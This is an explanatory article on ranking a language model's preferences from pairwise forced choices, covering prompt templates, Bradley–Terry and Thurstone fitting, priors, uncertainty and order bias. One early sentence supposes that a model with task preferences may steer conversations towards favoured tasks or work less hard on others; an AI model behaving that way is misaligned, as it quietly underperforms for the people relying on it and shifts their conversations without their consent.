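# Ranking a Language Model's Preferences with Pairwise Choices, Bradley–Terry Scores and Controls for Order Bias

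## How a model is asked to choose between pairs

A language model is a program that takes a text and continues it; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Pairwise preference measurement is a method for finding out which options such a model tends to pick. The options can be tasks, films, jokes, investments or states of the world. The researcher shows the model two options, records its answer, and repeats this for many other pairs. The researcher then fits a score to each option, where a higher score means that the model chooses the option more often. Sorting the options by score gives a ranking.

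Such a ranking is useful in practice. A model that prefers some tasks may steer a conversation towards them or work less hard on the others, as Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Revealed Preferences*. Models also make financial choices for people who never specified how much risk they will accept, a concern that Buchanan and Foster (2026) address in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*.

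In this literature, "preference" means a stable pattern of choice and implies nothing about experience. Wang and colleagues define it as a disposition to choose one thing over another, so that they can set aside whether AI systems are conscious or feel pleasure. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, use the word in an "as if" sense, meaning that the model behaves as though it had an ordering of the options, whatever its internal mechanism.

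### The forced-choice prompt

A forced choice is a question that gives the model two options and requires it to pick one. Many studies take their wording from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The prompt begins with a statement that two options describe observations about the state of the world, followed by the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" It then lists one outcome under the heading "Option A" and another under "Option B", and ends with an instruction to reply with only "A" or "B". The main experiments use 500 outcomes, each written as a short sentence, such as the model receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%.

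*Incoherent Values?* (2026) still uses the template almost word for word, and adds a second version for models that reason in writing before they answer. In that version the model may reason at length but must finish with "Answer: A" or "Answer: B". Other studies change the question to suit their material. Jee and Shaw's *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the model the titles and years of two films and asks which one it prefers. Wang and colleagues also have the model begin the task it has picked, because they consider a choice with consequences better evidence than a statement alone.

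According to Jee and Shaw, developers train models to avoid explicit value judgments, so asking a model outright what it likes tends to draw a hedged or evasive reply. Asking it to choose between two named films leaves less room for such a reply.

Ratings are the other obvious alternative, but models use few of the available numbers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 grade chatbot answers from 0 to 100, and it used only about 20 distinct values. On 7,000 pairs of answers, separate grades produced a tie 59.8% of the time. When the same model compared the two answers directly, with ties still allowed, the rate fell to 3.9%. Where the grades had tied but a reference label favoured one answer, direct comparison agreed with the label 78.5% of the time. The experiment tested judgments of quality rather than the model's own preferences,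 but coarse ratings would cause the same ties in either case. Landesberg also warns that comparison can amplify a judge's biases on some tasks.

Pairwise comparison is sometimes less reliable than scoring each item separately. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), models judged candidate replies to people's situations. Comparisons reached a reliability of 0.8 with 1.6 calls per reply, while separate scores took about seven. For the overall quality of a reply, though, separate scores were more reliable.

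In a forced choice, a model that is indifferent must still write a letter, and that letter looks the same as one that reflects a preference. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to compare abstract values such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them reply "Equal Preference" or "Depends". Depending on the model, between 48.2% and 100% of the replies were neutral. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), which studies social bias, gives less cause for concern. It found that a neutral option rarely moved the results by more than 5 percentage points, and that when a model chose a side, its answers resembled those it gave under a forced choice. The two studies used very different questions, and *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes even the direction of the format's effect as disputed. It seems safest to treat a large gap in a ranking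 as informative and to be wary of a small one, which may rest on answers the model gave only because it could not decline.

### From probabilities to a letter

A model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Before each token it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If a is the logit of the token "A", then

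P("A") = e^(a/τ) ÷ (the sum of e^(u/τ) over the logits u of all tokens).

Here τ is the temperature, which the researcher sets. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. If the prompt allows only "A" or "B", those two tokens should get almost all of the probability. Buchanan and Foster measure how much they get, and point out that at any temperature above zero the rest of the vocabulary always gets a little.

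Dividing P("A") by P("A") + P("B") gives p, the probability of "A" among the two valid answers. Much of the mathematics in later sections uses a different scale for the same quantity, the log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p/(1 − p)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. An even choice has log-odds of 0. A probability of 73% corresponds to 1, 88% to 2 and 95% to 3, and probabilities below one half give negative values, so that 27% corresponds to −1. The scale suits language models because the log-odds can be read straight off the logits. Both letters have the same denominator in the softmax formula. It cancels when one probability is divided by the other, and what remains is

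log-odds of "A" over "B" = (a − b)/τ,

with b the logit of "B".

Temperature stretches or shrinks this gap. If the logit of "A" exceeds that of "B" by 1, the model answers "A" in 73% of trials at temperature 1, 62% at temperature 2 and 88% at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the share approaches 100%, however small the original gap. In the limit, called greedy decoding, the model always writes its most probable next token, so repeating a question normally gets the same answer. Jee and Shaw use greedy decoding and check this consistency by asking the same question ten times for a sample of film pairs and requiring at least 95% agreement.

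Mazeika and colleagues instead sample ten answers per prompt at temperature 1.0. Sampling keeps some information about the strength of a preference, because a model that gives "A" a probability of 60% will usually write a few Bs in ten attempts, while greedy decoding would produce "A" every time at either 60% or 99%. In tests on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the average values they fitted to the outcomes barely changed with temperature (correlations were above 0.99) and were more sensitive to the number of samples.

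A researcher can record the model's answer in two ways. The letter readout keeps only the letter the model wrote, and the researcher counts how often each letter appears. The graded readout keeps the probability the model gave to each answer.

*Social Priors* (2026), a study of how descriptions of users affect a model's behaviour, uses the graded readout. It takes the probabilities of the two letters at the first token of the reply, which requires access to the model's internal numbers. Buchanan and Foster have that access for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. For the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they instead sample choices repeatedly, as an economist would with human subjects.

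### Collecting the choices

Chawla and colleagues publish their collection procedure as an explicit algorithm, so it is a good one to follow. They asked seven open-weight models about four sets of 50 items: jokes, people in a self-driving-car dilemma, US cities and radioactive isotopes. The procedure for the jokes runs as follows.

1. Take two jokes and draw two different letters at random from the alphabet as their labels, say K and R.
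2. Write the instructions in four wordings. Two of them cast the model as a comedian and two do not; within each of these, one tells the model to select the funnier joke and the other to determine which joke is funnier.
3. Under each wording, write the prompt in both presentation orders, once with joke K listed first and once with joke R listed first. The pair now has eight prompts.
4. Send each prompt M times, at the model's default temperature.
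5. Search each reply for the chosen label. "K" gives joke K one win over joke R, and "R" the reverse. Discard a reply that contains neither.
6. Move on to the next pair, until every joke has met every other.

The result is a square table of win counts, with one row and one column per item. The cell in row i and column j holds the number of times the model chose item i over item j. The meaning of a win depends on the question. In the car dilemma, the model chooses which person to sacrifice, so the item with the most wins is the person the model protects least.

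Steps 1 to 3 include variations because a model's choice depends on wording and presentation order as well as on the two items. Order bias is any change in the choice caused by presentation order. It can come from a tendency to choose the option in a given place (position bias), a tendency to choose a given label such as "A" (label bias), or both.

How well a design balances the effects of position and label depends on small details. Read literally, the algorithm draws the letters once per pair and ties each letter to its joke, so joke K keeps the letter K when the order is swapped. This balances position within every pair, but a bias towards the letter K evens out only across the many pairs in which K is assigned to other jokes. In the template of Mazeika and colleagues, the first option is always "A", so swapping two outcomes changes both position and label. This balances both effects but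 cannot show which one changed the answer.

Discarding replies leaves some pairs with fewer comparisons than others, and the losses may not be random. Chawla and colleagues report that models often refuse to choose in difficult ethical situations, so the hardest dilemmas may well lose the most comparisons.

### What a full set of comparisons costs

With N options there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, because each of the N options meets N − 1 others and this count includes every pair twice. The number of questions is then

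N(N − 1)/2 × 2 × wordings × samples,

where the 2 stands for the two presentation orders. For 50 options there are 50 × 49/2 = 1,225 pairs. Both orders make 2,450 prompts, and four wordings make 9,800. With ten samples of each, the model has to answer 98,000 questions. Greedy decoding brings this back to 9,800, since repeating a question adds nothing when the answer does not change. The whole collection by Chawla and colleagues, seven models on four sets of items, took about 251 hours of GPU time (a GPU is the type of processor that runs these models), and a single model, Qwen 3.6 35B, accounted for 178 of them.

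The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of options, so asking about every pair soon becomes impractical. The 500 outcomes of Mazeika and colleagues form 124,750 pairs, and asking about each pair ten times in each order would take about 2.5 million questions per model. They instead query a random selection of pairs, fit provisional values, and then use the remaining questions mostly on pairs of outcomes with similar values and few comparisons so far, because a comparison between a clear favourite and a clear loser has a predictable result and adds little information.

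Jee and Shaw do something similar with 200 films and 20,000 comparisons per model. They acknowledge that, as a result, films that do well early receive more comparisons. They repeat the procedure five times to see whether the rankings agree. Wang and colleagues instead reduce the number of comparisons by design. They sort 200 questions into ten categories and compare each question only with those that have the same number in other categories, which leaves 900 of the 19,900 possible pairs.

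### Counterbalancing and random order

Counterbalancing means presenting every pair in both orders equally often. Chawla and colleagues, Mazeika and colleagues, and *Social Priors* do this. The alternative is to randomize the order on each trial, as Wang and colleagues, and Jee and Shaw, do.

Randomization puts each option first half the time on average, but the split for an individual pair can be uneven. If a pair gets ten trials in random order, there is about an 11% chance that one of the two options comes first at least eight times. The imbalance gets worse with fewer trials per pair. The 20,000 film comparisons are spread over 19,900 possible pairs, so at least 9,900 pairs came up at most once and were never tested in both orders. Over the whole set, a film still appears first about as often as second, which protects its score fairly well but doesn't protect the result for any single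 pair.

Wang and colleagues correct for order bias in the analysis by fitting one additional number per model, which represents the advantage or disadvantage of being listed first. Counterbalancing, which presents each pair in both orders, keeps the design balanced without this estimate but doubles the number of distinct prompts. It also lets a researcher check whether the model picked the same option from a pair both times. Neither method removes order bias from the individual answers.

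### Four tasks with known scores

Real models do not come with a list of correct scores, so it is hard to tell from real data whether a method has found the right ones. The following sections therefore use an invented model with four tasks and true scores fixed in advance:

| Task | True score |
|---|---|
| Writing a poem | 1.5 |
| Debugging a program | 0.5 |
| Summarizing a text | −0.5 |
| Sorting a list | −1.5 |

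Four tasks form six pairs. Two orders, four wordings and ten samples give each pair 80 comparisons, and the whole set 480. Suppose for now that the model has no order bias and that the log-odds of choosing one task over another equal the difference between their scores, which is the rule of the Bradley–Terry model in the next section. Poem and debugging differ by 1, so the model picks the poem in 73% of their 80 comparisons, or about 58 times. Poem and sorting differ by 3, which gives 95%, or about 76 times. The expected table of win counts, rounded to whole wins, looks like this, with each row showing how often the task on the left beat the task at the top:

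| | Poem | Debugging | Summary | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem | – | 58 | 70 | 76 |
| Debugging | 22 | – | 58 | 70 |
| Summary | 10 | 22 | – | 58 |
| Sorting | 4 | 10 | 22 | – |

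## Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the choices

The Bradley–Terry model turns a table of win counts into one score per option. It assumes that the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two scores:

P(i over j) = σ(s_i − s_j), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts log-odds back into a probability, so this is the rule that the four invented tasks followed.

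An equivalent form gives each option a positive number called a strength, g_i = e^(s_i), so that

P(i over j) = g_i/(g_i + g_j).

An option of strength 3 beats an option of strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. Scores are easier to interpret, but strengths simplify some calculations.

The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the model in 1929 as a way to rank players in a tournament. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, after whom it is named, rediscovered it in 1952. In *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, Newman (2022) reviews this history and mentions other uses, such as consumer choice surveys and studies of animal dominance.

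Only the differences between scores have meaning. Adding 5 to every score leaves every difference, and so every probability, unchanged. The choices therefore don't determine the overall level, and the researcher has to set it by convention. Newman sets the average score to zero, which makes an option's strength equal to its odds of beating an average option. The poem's score of 1.5 therefore describes only its place among these four tasks. A language model that disliked all four could produce the same scores, and adding several unpopular tasks to the set would raise the poem's score without any change in the model.

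The size of the gaps also depends on the temperature, which stretches or shrinks the log-odds. Gaps from two language models are comparable only if the researcher collected both sets of choices in the same way.

### The likelihood

To fit the model, the researcher looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Let w_ij be the number of times option i beat option j. If the choices are independent of one another, the probability of the whole table is the product of the probabilities of all the single choices. This product, viewed as a function of the strengths, is the likelihood. Its logarithm is easier to handle:

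ℓ = Σ w_ij ln[g_i/(g_i + g_j)], summed over all ordered pairs i, j.

Let W_i be the total number of wins of option i, and n_ij = w_ij + w_ji the number of comparisons between i and j. Collecting terms gives

ℓ = Σ_i W_i ln g_i − Σ_(i<j) n_ij ln(g_i + g_j).

The individual results have dropped out of this expression. Two tables with the same total wins and the same numbers of comparisons give the same scores, even if the wins came against different opponents. Setting the derivative to zero for each option leads to a simple condition:

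W_i = Σ_j n_ij P(i over j).

With the best-fitting scores, the Bradley–Terry model predicts the same number of wins for each option as it actually had. If every pair has been compared equally often, ranking the options by score gives the same order as ranking them by total wins, but the scores also show how far apart the options are. When some options have faced stronger opponents than others, the fit is needed to determine the order too.

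The fitted scores for the four tasks in the table are 1.46, 0.49, −0.49 and −1.46. The true scores are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. The differences come from rounding the expected wins to whole numbers.

### The MM algorithm

No formula gives the best strengths directly, because each depends on all the others. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) finds them by minorization–maximization (MM). This iterative procedure replaces the log-likelihood with a simpler function that lies below it, maximizes that function, and repeats from the new estimates. For the Bradley–Terry model, MM gives the same steps that Zermelo published in 1929.

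The awkward part of the log-likelihood is −ln(g_i + g_j), which ties two strengths together. The logarithm is a curve that never rises above its tangent lines, so for any positive numbers x and y

−ln x ≥ 1 − ln y − x/y,

with equality only when x = y. Now let h_i be the current estimate of g_i. Take x = g_i + g_j and y = h_i + h_j, and put the right-hand side in place of every −ln(g_i + g_j). The result is

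Q = Σ_i W_i ln g_i − Σ_(i<j) n_ij (g_i + g_j)/(h_i + h_j) + a constant.

Q never exceeds ℓ, and the two are equal at the current estimates. In Q, no term ties two unknown strengths together, so each can be maximized separately. The derivative with respect to g_i is W_i/g_i − Σ_j n_ij/(h_i + h_j), and setting it to zero gives the update:

new g_i = W_i ÷ Σ_j [n_ij/(h_i + h_j)].

A step cannot lower the likelihood, because

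ℓ(new) ≥ Q(new) ≥ Q(old) = ℓ(old).

The first inequality holds because Q never exceeds ℓ, the second because the new strengths maximize Q, and the equality because Q and ℓ have the same value at the old strengths.

Hunter shows that the log-likelihood is concave when written in terms of the scores, so it has no lower local maximum where the algorithm could stop. If a maximum exists, the algorithm converges to it from any starting values.

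### A fit by hand

Suppose a language model compares three options, X, Y and Z, ten times per pair. X beats Y 7–3, Y beats Z 7–3, and X beats Z 9–1. In total, X has 16 wins, Y has 10 and Z has 4.

Start with every strength at 1. Each option has two opponents, so the denominator of the update is 10/2 + 10/2 = 10 for all three, and the new strengths are 1.6, 1.0 and 0.4. In the second round the denominators differ:

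- X: 16 ÷ (10/2.6 + 10/2.0) = 16 ÷ 8.85 = 1.81
- Y: 10 ÷ (10/2.6 + 10/1.4) = 10 ÷ 10.99 = 0.91
- Z: 4 ÷ (10/2.0 + 10/1.4) = 4 ÷ 12.14 = 0.33

Each score is the logarithm of the corresponding strength. The next table shows the log-likelihood, which rises with each update, and the gaps between neighbouring scores.

| Updates | X | Y | Z | Gap X–Y | Gap Y–Z | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
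| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −20.79 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.92 | −16.00 |
| 2 | 1.81 | 0.91 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 1.02 | −15.65 |
| 10 | 2.05 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.97 | −15.53 |

Both gaps converge to about 0.97. If we set the average score to zero, the scores are 0.97 for X, 0 for Y and −0.97 for Z.

These scores predict 7.25 wins for X over Y, 7.25 for Y over Z and 8.75 for X over Z. The actual results were 7, 7 and 9, so each prediction is off by 0.25, but the totals match. For example, X's predicted total is 7.25 + 8.75 = 16 wins, the same as its actual total.

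### Faster methods

MM can be slow on large problems. Newman rearranges the same condition for the maximum into a different update:

new g_i = Σ_j [w_ij g_j/(g_i + g_j)] ÷ Σ_j [w_ji/(g_i + g_j)].

He proves that the new method also converges to the highest likelihood when it updates one strength at a time. In his tests on simulated tournaments with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, it took 12 rounds on average, compared with 1,270 for Zermelo's method. In the example with X, Y and Z, it brings both gaps to 0.97 in three rounds, compared with ten for the MM updates above.

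This gain depends on updating one strength at a time. Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, show that Newman's update may never converge if it changes all the strengths at once. A programmer could run into this problem by computing the whole list at once, which is natural in many languages.

Newton's method is another common choice. It uses the curvature of the log-likelihood to choose each step, so it needs few steps, but each one requires solving a system of equations that involves every option. The work per step grows with the cube of the number of options. Newton's method also lacks the guarantee that each step raises the likelihood. When Hunter fitted an extension of the model to the 2002 NASCAR season, with 83 drivers, he had to use an MM step instead whenever the Newton step lowered the likelihood. This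 hybrid took 10 steps and 14.45 million arithmetic operations, compared with 26 steps and 0.22 million operations for MM alone.

For 50 jokes or 200 films, the choice of method hardly matters, since any of these should finish quickly on a modern computer. Many researchers don't need to write an algorithm, because standard software for generalized linear models can do the fit, as *Bradley-Terry Models in R* explains. The data need one row per comparison, with a 1 in the column of the first option, a −1 in the column of the second and zeros elsewhere. The program then runs a logistic regression without a constant. Adding one would estimate the order offset.

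### When the scores run off to infinity

Suppose X had beaten both Y and Z 10–0. Raising X's score would always make those 20 wins more probable without making any other observed choice less probable. The likelihood would therefore keep rising with X's score and never reach a maximum.

Lester Ford showed in 1957 that, in general, finite, unique scores exist if each group has at least one win over the other however the options are split into two groups. The condition fails if one group in a split never loses to the other. This includes the case where the two groups were never compared, so the data can't determine how far apart they are. Researchers often describe the choices as a network with an arrow from each option to every option it has beaten. The condition is then that one can follow the arrows from any option to any other.

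Preference data can easily fail this test. For example, one of the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues use is an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth, and a model may well reject it in every comparison. Greedy decoding increases the risk because it turns close results into unanimous ones.

One response is to drop the options that cause the problem. Hunter removed four racing drivers who had finished last in every race they entered, and Newman removed three of 66 monkeys from a study of dominance. In a study of preferences, this would discard the options that the language model chooses or rejects most consistently, which may be the most interesting ones.

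Most researchers would do better to add a prior, which is an assumption, made before seeing any data, about which scores are plausible. Newman recommends one that has the same effect as giving each option two fictitious comparisons against an average opponent, one won and one lost. Every option then has at least one win and one loss, so finite scores always exist. Researchers can get the same result by subtracting from the log-likelihood a penalty that grows as the scores move away from zero. Hunter suggests adding a tiny fraction of a win for each option over every other, but warns that the effect on the estimates is unknown.

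A prior pulls all the scores towards the middle. In the original example, Newman's prior shrinks the two gaps from 0.97 to 0.88. The effect fades as real comparisons accumulate, except when the data put no upper limit on a gap. If X wins 10–0 against both opponents while Y beats Z 7–3, the prior places X about 2.85 above Y, and a prior with a tenth of the weight places it about 5 above. The data show that X comes first, but the size of its lead depends mostly on the researcher's choice of prior. Researchers who report such a gap should state which prior they used.

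Priors can also slow the calculation. Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou (2020), in *Convergence Rates of Gradient Descent and MM Algorithms for Bradley-Terry Models*, prove that convergence can become arbitrarily slow as the prior becomes weaker. In Newman's tests on 35,741 plays from American football, Zermelo's method took 49 rounds without a prior and 19,200 with one. This is probably because the data determine only the differences between teams' scores. The overall level depends on the prior alone, which is very weak compared with so much data.

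### Ties as half wins

Some studies allow a neutral answer, and others record a tie when the model picks a different option in each presentation order. The usual way to enter a tie is to give each option half a win. Newman describes this as the simplest approach, and Elo chess ratings also use it. The MM update works with fractions, so it needs no change.

A tie counts as half a win for each option, which is enough to satisfy Ford's condition. If one group of options has never lost to another but has tied with it once, the scores stay finite.

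Under this method, ten ties between two options count the same as five wins for each, so a language model that always declines to choose gets the same scores as one that chooses each option half the time. Extensions of the Bradley–Terry model with a separate tie parameter distinguish these cases.

### How uncertain the scores are

A fitted score is an estimate that would differ slightly with another set of answers from the same language model. The curvature of the log-likelihood at its peak indicates how much the score would vary. The sharper the peak, the worse nearby scores fit the data and the smaller the variation. Inverting the matrix of second derivatives gives approximate standard errors.

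For X, Y and Z the peak is rather flat. The gap of 0.97 between X and Y has a standard error of 0.61, so its 95% confidence interval, −0.22 to 2.16, includes zero. The gap between X and Z is 1.94, with an interval from 0.59 to 3.30. Ten comparisons per pair are therefore enough to rank X above Z, but not to place Y. The table of the four tasks uses 80 comparisons per pair, which reduces the standard error of the gap between the poem and debugging to about 0.2.

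These are standard errors of the gaps between scores. The standard error of a single score depends on how the zero point is chosen. In his racing example, Hunter set one driver's score to zero. That driver had entered only one race, so even drivers who had entered all 36 had standard errors of about 1.05. Most of that uncertainty must come from the reference driver, and the gap between two regular drivers would be known much more precisely.

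Many researchers prefer to estimate uncertainty with the bootstrap. They resample the recorded comparisons with replacement to make a new data set of the original size, refit the scores, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of each item's refitted scores gives its 95% interval. In the parametric version, they simulate new choices from the fitted probabilities instead of resampling the recorded ones.

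Hunter points out that some simulated data sets will violate Ford's condition even if the real one satisfied it. For X, Y and Z the probability is about 2%, mostly because X wins all its comparisons or Z loses all its comparisons. About 20 of 1,000 repetitions would therefore have no finite scores. Leaving them out would make the intervals too narrow, because they are the most extreme cases. Using a prior in every refit solves the problem but introduces the shrinkage described above.

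What to redraw matters even more with language models. Both the standard errors and the simple bootstrap treat the choices as independent, but the 80 comparisons behind each pair of tasks come from eight prompts with ten samples each. If one wording favours poems, it does so in all of its samples. Redrawing individual answers captures the randomness of sampling but not the effect of wording, so the intervals will usually be too narrow. Redrawing whole wordings includes that effect, though four wordings are too few to estimate it well. Under greedy decoding, repeated answers to one prompt should count as a single observation.

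### Choosing which pairs to ask about

A comparison contributes more to the fit when the two options have similar scores. If p is the probability that the first option wins, one comparison adds p(1 − p) to the precision of the estimated gap between their scores. This is 0.25 for options with equal scores, 0.20 for a gap of 1, 0.10 for a gap of 2 and 0.045 for a gap of 3. One comparison between two tasks with equal scores therefore adds more precision than five between the poem and sorting a list, whose scores differ by 3.

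The researcher doesn't know the scores in advance, so an adaptive design has to estimate them along the way. Mazeika and colleagues start with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often. They then add batches of pairs that the language model has not yet compared, refitting all the values after each batch. They choose pairs whose outcomes have similar values and few earlier comparisons. If too few pairs qualify, they relax both thresholds and, if necessary, fill the batch with random pairs.

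Choosing questions this way reportedly predicts choices more accurately than choosing the same number at random. The limit on earlier comparisons keeps the procedure from concentrating on a few outcomes, and the random start makes it likely that a chain of comparisons links all the outcomes.

Adaptive selection makes raw win counts misleading. It soon pairs each outcome mostly with others of similar popularity, so popular and unpopular outcomes both win about half the time. The fitted scores correct for this because they depend on which opponents each outcome was paired with, as well as how often it won.

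However, an adaptive design makes the statistical theory less secure because it deliberately makes the number of comparisons for each pair depend on the strengths. Han and colleagues analyse a version of the model in which that number does not depend on them. The likelihood formula stays the same, but intervals calculated as if the researcher had fixed the pairs in advance may be wrong. Presentation order also has the most influence on close pairs, so an adaptive design makes many of its comparisons where order bias is strongest.

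Mazeika and colleagues mention an optional last step, in which the researcher adds the provisional fit's confident predictions for pairs that the language model never compared to the data and refits. Because these predictions agree with the provisional fit by construction, they can make preferences look more orderly than the recorded choices were, and any test of consistency should leave them out.

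### Thurstone's model

Mazeika and colleagues do not use the Bradley–Terry model for their rankings. They use an older idea from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which the value of an option varies from one occasion to the next. Each time the language model meets an outcome, its value is a random draw from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean m and variance v. The outcome with the higher draw wins. This gives

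P(i over j) = Φ[(m_i − m_j)/√(v_i + v_j)],

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The means provide the ranking.

If all the variances are equal, Thurstone's model and the Bradley–Terry model are nearly the same. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) treats them as one model with two different curves for turning a gap into a probability. After rescaling, the curves differ by less than one percentage point everywhere. Thurstone's normal curve flattens sooner at the ends, so it gives upsets a lower probability when the gap is large. At a gap of 6 in log-odds, the weaker option wins about once in 400 comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model and about once in 5,000 under the rescaled normal curve. A few surprising answers can therefore move Thurstone's values more than Bradley–Terry scores.

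Either curve may be wrong for a given set of data. Yamasaki proposes estimating the curve along with the scores, requiring only that a larger gap between two scores never lowers the higher-scoring option's probability of winning. This avoids assuming the wrong shape, but the likelihood may no longer have a single peak, so the method is not guaranteed to find the best fit.

The separate variances in Thurstone's model make a bigger difference. An option with a large variance gives results closer to 50–50 against every other option, whatever its mean. An option might have a large variance because its text is vague and the language model reads it differently under different wordings. The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent such an option, because moving its score towards one option's score moves it away from another's. Thurstone's model can, but it needs two numbers per option, and the variance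 is hard to estimate from a few comparisons.

The simpler model is usually a sensible start when a study needs only a ranking. The case for separate variances is stronger if the study also uses the sizes of the gaps between scores and has enough comparisons for each option.

### What one score per option assumes

The Bradley–Terry model places all the options on a single line, and this restricts the choices it can describe. One consequence is strong stochastic transitivity. It requires that if the model chooses i over j at least half the time, and j over k at least half the time, then

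P(i over k) ≥ the larger of P(i over j) and P(j over k).

This holds because the gap between i and k is the sum of two non-negative gaps, so it is at least as large as either one. A larger gap means a higher probability.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes more than this, because it requires the log-odds to add up exactly. A result of 7–3 corresponds to log-odds of 0.85. Two such steps add up to 1.69, so the model predicts that X will beat Z in 84% of comparisons. In the example X won 90%, a difference that ten comparisons could easily produce by chance.

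Thurstone's model with separate variances can violate strong stochastic transitivity. For example, suppose three options have means 2, 1 and 0 and variances 0.5, 0.5 and 8.5. The first beats the second 84% of the time, and the second beats the third 63% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity then requires the first to beat the third at least 84% of the time, but it does so only 75% of the time. Ranking the options by their means still agrees with every majority, but no set of scores with one per option reproduces these probabilities.

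Similar options can cause the same problem. A language model might choose a kayak with a paddle over the same kayak without one in 90% of trials, but split evenly between either kayak and a horse. The paddle is an obvious improvement, but it has little bearing on whether a kayak is better than a horse. With ten comparisons per pair, the Bradley–Terry fit predicts that the kayak with the paddle beats the one without it 76% of the time instead of 90%, and beats the horse 64% of the time instead of 50%.

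Cycles are a worse problem. Suppose X beats Y 7–3, Y beats Z 7–3, and Z beats X 7–3. Each option has ten wins, so all three get the same score, as they would if the language model had been indifferent. To tell these two cases apart, a researcher has to compare the predicted probabilities with the observed shares for each pair, preferably on comparisons not used in the fit, or test transitivity directly, as several studies of real language models have done.

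## Where order bias comes from and how large it is

If choices followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, swapping two options in the prompt would change nothing. With most language models, it changes some of the answers. Buchanan and Foster tested an extreme case by offering twelve models two investments, labelled with letters, that had the same expected return and the same risk. Each letter should have received half of the answers, but in nine of the twelve models, the less popular letter averaged under 5%.

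### Position or label

A model that behaves this way may favour the first position, the letter "A", or both. Buchanan and Foster's prompt, like the template of Mazeika and colleagues, always lists "A" first, so the two effects cannot be told apart.

To separate them, a researcher has to assign the labels independently of position, so that "B" comes first in half of the prompts. Let q be the amount that first place adds to an option's log-odds, and r the amount that the letter "A" adds, with second place and the letter "B" subtracting the same amounts. Options i and j then need four prompts:

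| Place of option i | Label of option i | Log-odds of choosing i |
|---|---|---|
| First | A | s_i − s_j + q + r |
| Second | B | s_i − s_j − q − r |
| First | B | s_i − s_j + q − r |
| Second | A | s_i − s_j − q + r |

The usual template produces only the top two rows, which give the sum q + r but not q or r separately. The bottom two rows give q − r, so the four rows together determine both values. Suppose q is 1 and r is −1, so that the model is more likely to choose an option listed first and less likely to choose one labeled "A". The usual template would show no order bias, while a prompt that lists "B" first would show a large one.

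People rarely list option B before option A, as this design does, so a model may react to the odd layout. Random letters such as K and R, which Chawla and colleagues use, mostly avoid the problem. Researchers can also drop the labels. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) asked models which of two colours is best for a child's room and had them reply with the name of the colour. That prompt has no labels, so any effect of order comes from position.

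Researchers disagree about whether an option's label or its position has the stronger effect. *GYROval* reviews this dispute, starting with Zheng and colleagues, who argued at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2024 that labels matter more. On a balanced sample of 1,000 four-option questions, the early open-weight model LLaMA-30B picked "A" 34.6% of the time and "D" only 15.8%, while GPT-3.5 favoured "C", picking it 32.3% of the time. Rearranging the letters hardly changed how uneven the answers were, but removing them lowered a measure of the unevenness from 5.5 to 1.0 for GPT-3.5 and from 28.7 to 13.7 for another early model, Falcon-7B.

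Almost half of the unevenness in the Falcon result remained without any letters, so position bias could still be sizeable. Removing the letters also changes the task, because the researcher then has to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the full text of each answer. This change lowered accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on one set of questions and 7.0 on another.

Later studies found biases in different directions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a preference for "A" across 43 models, even when they randomized the order of the answers. But if the letters stay in alphabetical order, "A" always comes first, so a preference for the first position would explain the result equally well. Rupprecht and colleagues found a preference for later options. *GYROval* concludes that the size of the bias is well established but its direction is still disputed.

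Those studies mostly used questions with four or more answers. The two-colour prompt has no labels, yet GPT-4o-mini picked whichever of two similar blues came first in 98 of 100 trials, so position alone can produce a nearly total bias. Buchanan and Foster also replaced "A" and "B" with random tokens and report no meaningful difference, though they give no figures. That fits an effect of position better than a bias towards one letter.

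The word the model has to write can also affect its choice. In a second experiment by Yin and colleagues, models compared two résumés and answered with a candidate's name, which works like a label here. The researchers swapped the names between the résumés and listed every combination in both orders to separate the effect of the name from the effects of content and position. Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 82 of 128 comparisons, or 64%.

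Label bias and position bias both occur, and their relative size seems to depend on the model and the format. A researcher who uses the usual template and only wants a ranking can treat them as one bias, because swapping the options reverses both. The distinction matters more to someone who hopes to remove the bias by changing the labels, since any position bias would remain.

### Three ways to measure it

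The first-choice rate is the share of answers that go to the option listed first. With counterbalancing, each option is listed first in half of its comparisons, so a model without order bias has a first-choice rate of 50% whatever its preferences.

A model can pick the first option half the time and still have order bias. GPT-4o-mini always picked the first résumé when comparing the strongest candidates and always picked the second when comparing the weakest. Across the two groups combined, it picked the first résumé exactly 50% of the time, even though position decided every answer.

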